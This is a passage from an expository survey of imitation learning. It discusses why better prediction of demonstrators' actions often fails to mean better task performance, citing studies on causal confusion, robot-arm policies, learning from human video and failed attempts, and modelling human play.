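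Suppose a video has three frames, and P is 1 when the robot is in the right situation and 0.1 when it isn't. A robot that goes through the frames in order earns 1 at its final step, while one that goes through them in reverse earns 0.01. In simulated robot-arm tasks with misaligned videos, ORCA's average return was 0.50 of the expert's, compared with 0.11 for the best frame-matching method.

A reward for doing steps in the right order depends on the history of the attempt, so totals of features computed from single frames can't express it. Joshi and colleagues' setting can express it, because a candidate reward scores the complete answer, and that score can depend on whether the steps come in the right order. A reward for order still lets the learner pause, hurry or move differently from the demonstrator, as long as it picks up the stick before it pushes the bottle.

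## Do learners that predict actions better also perform the task better?

Giving a learner more demonstrations usually improves both how well it predicts actions and how well it performs the task. But among learners trained on the same demonstrations, a better predictor may not perform better, and in some experiments the best predictor performs worst.

Researchers measure prediction on demonstrations left out of training, called *held-out* demonstrations, and measure performance by having the learner do the task. When better prediction doesn't come with better performance, the cause may be too little data, demonstrations that miss important situations, a policy class too weak for the task, or the training objective itself. Few experiments narrow the cause to one of these.

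### A light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's recorded actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is already on.

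Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, and the driver brakes 20 times for 50 frames each. A policy that brakes exactly when the brake light is on gets two frames wrong per stop. It misses the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and it brakes in the frame where the driver lets go, when the light is still on. It therefore predicts the driver's action correctly in 99.6 per cent of frames. But when this policy drives, the light is off at the start and only braking would turn it on, so the car never brakes.

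This is *causal confusion*, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action without causing it. De Haan and colleagues produced it deliberately in simple control tasks and Atari games. One learner got the usual observations, and another also got the demonstrator's previous action, which the games displayed as a small number on the screen. Both used the same network design and demonstrations, and both reached almost zero error on held-out recordings. The learner that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to score as well as the other, or never did. In Pong, it predicted held-out actions better than the other learner but scored lower.

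De Haan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent positions. Perplexity here measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Input | Perplexity on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
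| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted better and drove worse on every measure, although the collision counts varied a lot. A car's recent positions give useful information about its speed, but they also show what the driver has just been doing.

The learners in each pair differed only in their inputs, so a shortage of data or a weak network can't fully explain the gap. A better explanation is that the recordings contain few frames in which the previous action and the right action differ, because drivers mostly keep doing what they were doing a moment ago. Whether the car stops depends on what the learner does in those few frames. In some of the tasks, more demonstrations closed the gap, which fits this explanation.

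*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that researchers have confused causality with covariate shift. It attributes the trouble to a feedback loop, such as latching, in which the learner relies on features that reveal past actions and its own errors change those features. It proposes measuring the resulting shift in states and correcting for it directly.

De Haan and colleagues instead try to find the true causes of the expert's actions. If a state has n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to work with any of these sets by hiding random features. To choose between the sets, they either ask the expert about states where the resulting policies disagree most, or run the policies and compare their rewards. They report needing orders of magnitude fewer expert queries than DAgger. Both options still require new answers from the expert or a reward, which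 the recordings don't include.

Eye movements are another source of extra information. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025) recorded where people looked while they played Atari games and drove in a simulator, then trained the network to focus on the same parts of the image. It reports improving on behaviour cloning by about 2.8 times as much as other methods did in Atari and 1.8 times as much in driving. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian is probably looking at the pedestrian, so gaze data can help identify the reason for braking, which a record of the brake pedal doesn't include.

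### Robot arms that never start

The gap between prediction and task performance also appears when nobody has added misleading information. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) cites robomimic, a 2021 study of robots learning from human demonstrations. In that study, the copy of a policy that had the lowest loss on held-out data could perform 50 to 100 per cent worse than the best copy saved during the same training run.

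Cowling tested this on a real robot, with policies from another of his papers, *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026). A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball, ignore two red ones, and drop the green ball in a basket within 30 seconds. An operator recorded 225 demonstrations by controlling the arm remotely, and 25 of them were held out of training.

Cowling compared four designs. ACT and Diffusion Policy learned the task from scratch, while SmolVLA and π0.5 started from networks already trained on data from other robots. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts. Each figure comes from 20 to 50 attempts, so differences of less than about 25 points could be due to chance.

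| Policy | 12 demonstrations | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Diffusion Policy, opening pause removed | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

ACT is the clearest case of plain imitation working. With 12 demonstrations, it usually closed its gripper in the wrong place. With 25 or 50, it usually reached the ball but often lost it, and with 100 it succeeded 37 times out of 40. ACT's training minimises the absolute error in joint positions, which is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the errors follow a Laplace distribution (like a bell curve, but with a sharper peak and fatter tails).

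The other curves flatten or fall, and Cowling can't say whether this is a real limit. He used the same number of training steps for every amount of data, so he trained on each frame about 17 times less often with 200 demonstrations than with 12. The choice of weights to train also had a large effect. π0.5 succeeded in 130 of 200 attempts when Cowling trained the whole part of the network that produces actions, but in only 4 of 110 when he trained a small set of added weights equal to 0.07 per cent of the model. One model trained with the small set went from 0 to 5 successes in 10 when the learning rate was ten times higher, which suggests that it had not learned enough, rather than that the set was too weak to represent the task.

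Cowling measured prediction error by comparing the joint positions each policy chose with the operator's in the 25 held-out demonstrations. Within each design, policies with lower error tended to succeed more often. For ACT's 20 trained policies, the rank correlation was −0.88, where −1 would mean that ranking the policies from lowest to highest error also ranked them from most to least successful. But differences in the number of training demonstrations alone would have produced a correlation of about −0.89. Among policies trained on the same demonstrations, Cowling found no reliable relation between error and success. Noise is part of the reason, since two tests of the same policy differed by two successes in ten on average.

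Error was an even worse guide to success when comparing designs. At 200 demonstrations, designs with lower error tended to succeed less often, with a correlation of +0.90 between error and success. Diffusion Policy trained on the full recordings had the lowest error, but it succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts across all amounts of data. This comparison is partly unfair, because errors grow the further ahead a policy predicts, and Cowling scored each policy over the number of steps it would take before taking a new observation, which was 24 for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. SmolVLA and π0.5 were both scored over 50 steps. At 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38 per cent of the time and π0.5 73 per cent.

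Almost all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA's arm never moved. When the arm did move, the success rates were 71 and 73 per cent. Across all amounts of data, the arm never moved in 47 per cent of SmolVLA's attempts and 96 per cent of Diffusion Policy's. The held-out demonstrations can't be used to detect this failure, because the operator always moved the arm.

Each recording began with a pause of about three seconds before the operator moved. The correct prediction in those frames is to stay still, so a policy that never starts moving predicts nearly all of them correctly. Cowling removed the pause from the recordings and trained Diffusion Policy again. It then failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts and succeeded in 49.

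A policy trained by imitation can avoid this failure. The pause lasts about 90 frames on average. If those frames all look alike, a policy that matched the recordings exactly would have about a 1 in 90 chance of starting to move at each frame, so it would start within a few seconds on average. ACT and π0.5 learned from the same recordings, including the pause, and started every time. Diffusion Policy started in 16 of 50 attempts under brighter light, up from 2, so part of the problem was that the room was dimmer than during the demonstrations.

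The training loss can be a misleading measure of how well a policy predicts actions. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by removing noise added to recorded actions, and their loss measures how well they do this instead of the error in the final action. During training, their loss on held-out demonstrations rose two- to fivefold, while the error of the actions they chose stayed level or fell by up to 29 per cent. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every one of these runs a tenth of the way through, while the policies were still improving at predicting actions.

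All of this comes from one task on one arm, and the operator who scored the attempts knew which policy was running. Choosing policies by testing them also has difficulties. In *DexSuite* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, the last saved copy of ACT was the best in only 2 of 14 cases. When the researchers retested the copies that had scored best, their success rates fell by 7 percentage points on average.

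More demonstrations also don't help equally at all speeds. *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026) reports that going from 50 to 297 demonstrations raised ACT's success at normal speed from 27 to 100 per cent but made little difference at double speed. The demonstrations covered a range of speeds, so this isn't simply due to a lack of fast examples. The demonstrator's success rate fell by 16 percentage points at double speed, compared with 47 for the learner with the most data.

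Log loss on a language model's example answers could mislead in a similar way. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and only one of them decides whether it is correct. If fine-tuning lowers the log loss by 0.01 nats on each of the other 199 tokens, the total falls by 1.99 nats. If it also lowers the probability of the right deciding token from 0.9 to 0.5, the total rises by only 0.59 nats. The log loss improves, but the share of correct answers drops from 90 to 50 per cent. This can't happen once the model matches the writers exactly, but a model in training doesn't yet match them. One remedy is to score only the parts that matter. Cowling cites a 2026 robot study in which measuring action error only in the critical parts of a task predicted success better, but this requires knowing which parts are critical.

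### Copying the purpose of an action

When a robot's surroundings differ from the demonstration, exact copying may be useless. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, tested how well robots cope as the difference grows. The robot sees a video of a person doing a task, then has to do the same task with whatever is in front of it, without being told how much the scene has changed.

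The researchers collected more than 20,000 pairs of human and robot recordings, real and simulated. On a real two-armed robot, they compared four policies trained first on 15, 30 or 45 tasks, then on ten demonstrations of each new task. The table shows the average share of attempts that human judges counted as successful.

| Level | Change from the demonstration | Example: making tea with a tea bag | Success |
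|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Same bag in the same place | 42% |
| 1 | Layout | The bag is somewhere else | 42% |
| 2 | Different objects of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | 39% |
| 3 | Objects with a different use | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | 29% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that policies still work with a new layout or a similar object, but not with an object that must be used differently. The averages are weaker evidence for this than they look, because two-thirds of the drop between levels 2 and 3 came from one policy, XSkill, which fell from 56 to 29 per cent. ACT stayed at 33 per cent, and the other two fell by 4 and 9 points, which could easily be chance if each figure comes from about 75 attempts.

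Success on familiar tasks was also a poor guide to success on new ones. In simulation, the best version of ACT succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts at tasks from its training set, but in only 2 per cent at new tasks without further training. A version of another policy, VQ-BeT, had the best result on new tasks, at 13 per cent, despite succeeding in only 52 per cent of attempts at familiar ones. With ten demonstrations of each new task, ACT reached 84 per cent. The same network trained on those ten demonstrations alone reached 76 per cent, so training on the earlier tasks added only 8 percentage points.

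These results don't show that predicting actions is the wrong objective. The researchers froze the part of each network that interprets images or video and trained only the part that chooses actions, and that may not have been enough for the network to learn what a demonstration was for. They also used only one substitution for each task at each level, and some substitutions may require harder movements. None of the policies was designed for this test.

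An older approach builds the purpose into the method. Paxton, Jonathan and colleagues (2016), in *Do What I Want, Not What I Did*, had a robot arm assemble a magnetic structure. A programmer first describes the task as steps such as approach, grasp and align, with the conditions for each step and its effects. From the demonstrations, the robot learns how features such as the gripper's position relative to a part usually vary during each step. In a new scene it works out its own movements as follows:

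1. Generate many possible movements, and discard any that would hit something or bend a joint too far.
2. Give each remaining movement a weight according to how probable its features are under the demonstrations.
3. Generate new movements similar to those with the highest weights, and repeat until the results stop improving.

The planner also favours sequences of steps that the demonstrators chose more often. This method still searches for something probable under the demonstrations, but it compares relations between objects instead of motor commands. Moving the part 20 centimetres to the left changes the right commands but not the right relation between gripper and part. However, someone must write the description of the task in advance. The method can also fail in a narrow gap, where almost every movement it generates hits something.

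### Videos without robot actions

A video of a person cooking shows what happens to the food but contains no commands for a robot arm, so a learner can't clone the actions from it. Researchers use such videos in other ways, mostly to prepare a learner for training on a smaller number of robot demonstrations.

One approach is to train the network to predict what the camera will see next. *Ego Guidance* (2026) reports that adding more first-person human video steadily raised a robot's success in situations unlike its training data. Keeping only clips with a steady camera and visible hands worked better than using all of the human video or none of it.

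Another way is to invent the missing actions. In *LAPT-Scale* (2026), a model compares successive frames and compresses the change between them into a short list of numbers, which serves as an action label for training. The benefit grew with the amount of human video. But these numbers don't necessarily correspond to anything the robot can control separately, so the robot still needs training on its own body. The method may also fail if most of the change between frames comes from camera movement, or if something hides the hands.

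These studies weaken the idea that a recording needs action labels to be useful to a learner. They don't show that action labels are unnecessary, because both studies use robot data to connect what happens with what to command.

Demonstrations on the robot itself seem particularly useful for tasks that depend on contact and force. *FOMI* (2026) compares two ways of collecting demonstrations of such tasks. With 25 demonstrations per task collected by remote control of the robot, π0.5 succeeded 70.5 per cent of the time. With demonstrations collected without the robot, it succeeded 42.0 per cent of the time with 25 per task, 59.1 per cent with 50 and 78.4 per cent with 100. Recording without the robot was about twice as fast, so half an hour produces either 25 demonstrations by remote control or about 53 without the robot. Remote control therefore still led by roughly 11 points for the same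 collection time. *FOMI* suggests that this is because the camera view and movements in remote-control demonstrations match the robot exactly, which concerns the quality of the data rather than the objective.

### Learning from failed attempts

Behaviour cloning doesn't use failed attempts, because the learner would copy them. *Beyond Imitation: Self-Improving Robot Policies via Off-Policy Q-Planning* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to use failures without changing the cloned policy.

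They train a second network to estimate the value of a short sequence of actions, meaning how likely it is to lead to success and how soon. At first this network sees only the demonstrations. These all succeed, so it can learn little except how close an action brings the robot to finishing. The robot then practises:

1. The cloned policy proposes 32 or 64 possible sequences of actions.
2. The value network scores them, and the robot carries out a weighted average in which higher-scoring sequences count for more.
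3. After a set number of attempts, the value network trains on all of them, with a label for whether each one succeeded.

Giridhar and colleagues compared this with *filtered fine-tuning*, which clones only the robot's own successful attempts. The first task in the table is a set of ten long simulated tasks. The other two used a real two-armed robot, which made 20 attempts per round for five rounds.

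| Task | Cloned policy | After filtered fine-tuning | After value training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 (simulated) | 90% | 93.5% | 99% |
| Stacking cups | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| Putting a card in a wallet | 25% | 30% | 80% |

The cloned policy, the network that predicts the demonstrator's actions, stayed the same throughout, but the robot did much better. The comparison with filtered fine-tuning shows that extra practice alone isn't enough.

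The result is weaker evidence about the objective than it first seems, because the value network had more information. It learned from failures as well as successes, and a person labelled each attempt on the real robot. A small part of the gain may also come from averaging the proposed action sequences. The estimated values lie between 0 and 1, and with the settings used, the best sequence can count at most 2.7 times as much as the worst. Every sequence therefore contributes substantially to the average, which could smooth out individual errors. Averaging can't explain the later improvement, though, since only the value network changed during practice.

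The method also still depends on copying, because the value network can't choose a sequence that works if the cloned policy never proposes one. Giridhar and colleagues say that the method can't learn a task from scratch, and that its gains depend on how good and how varied the cloned policy is.

### Learners that cannot copy the demonstrator

Sometimes no amount of data would let a learner match the demonstrator. A self-driving car may be unable to recognise a police officer's hand signals, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies how a learner can do as well as possible despite such limits.

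Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and the recordings don't show which ones are costly. In general it must practise the task, or know how the task responds to actions, to find out. One of their theoretical algorithms assumes that it knows the transition probabilities. It picks the candidate policy whose occupancy measure (how often each action occurs in each state) seems closest to the demonstrator's. With discount factor γ, its value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

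3D/(1 − γ) + a term that shrinks as demonstrations accumulate,

where D is the distance between the demonstrator's occupancy measure and that of the best candidate. With D = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the first term is 0.6, out of a largest possible total reward of 10. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce it, and neither does a better optimiser.

Their practical method is a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. Like Abbeel and Ng's method, it alternates between updating the reward function and improving the policy. Searching for good actions from the start of the task can take a very long time, so earlier researchers let the learner start practising from states in the demonstrations. Someone learning a backflip could then practise the landing before mastering the jump.

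This can waste effort if the learner can't copy the demonstrator. A robot might learn to finish a backflip from halfway but be unable to get halfway on its own. It might also learn to bring a peg close to a hole, as a person would, but lack the sense of touch needed to push it in. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add starting states from other recordings, such as less skilled attempts by a similar robot. They prove that this helps if the added states cover the states that the best policy available to the learner would visit. Their experiments on simulated movement tasks, with learners limited in several ways, agree with this.

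These experiments deliberately use a weak policy class, so it is clearly part of the explanation. When a learner can't carry out a demonstrator's best actions, those actions can be poor examples to learn from, and recordings of a less capable demonstrator may be more useful.

### When predicting people is the aim

In some applications, the aim is to predict what people will do, so a learner that does the task better than they do has failed. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues trained a chess program, Maia, on games between people of a given skill level. Maia predicted human moves more accurately than much stronger chess programs did, and was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on. Strong programs predict amateurs' moves poorly because they avoid the mistakes that amateurs make. Accuracy on held-out games directly measures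 success at this task.

Cooperation requires both predicting a person and doing the task. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues studied this with a game based on Overcooked, in which two players share a kitchen and prepare soup. Programs trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a model of a human player built by behaviour cloning. Programs trained with such a model did better than the self-trained programs when paired with the model or with real people, although the advantage was smaller with people.

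One explanation is that the cloned model behaved enough like a person to prepare the other player for working with one, which didn't require it to cook well. Another is that any unfamiliar partner would have helped, because a program that practises only with itself never plays with a partner who stands in the wrong place or takes the wrong ingredient.

Later evidence supports the second explanation. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained a program with a varied group of artificial partners, including half-trained ones that played badly. It scored higher with people than a program trained with a cloned human model. In this game, training with varied partners helped more than training with one imperfect model of human play. A more accurate human model might have changed the result, since a model cloned from few games leaves out much of how people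 differ.
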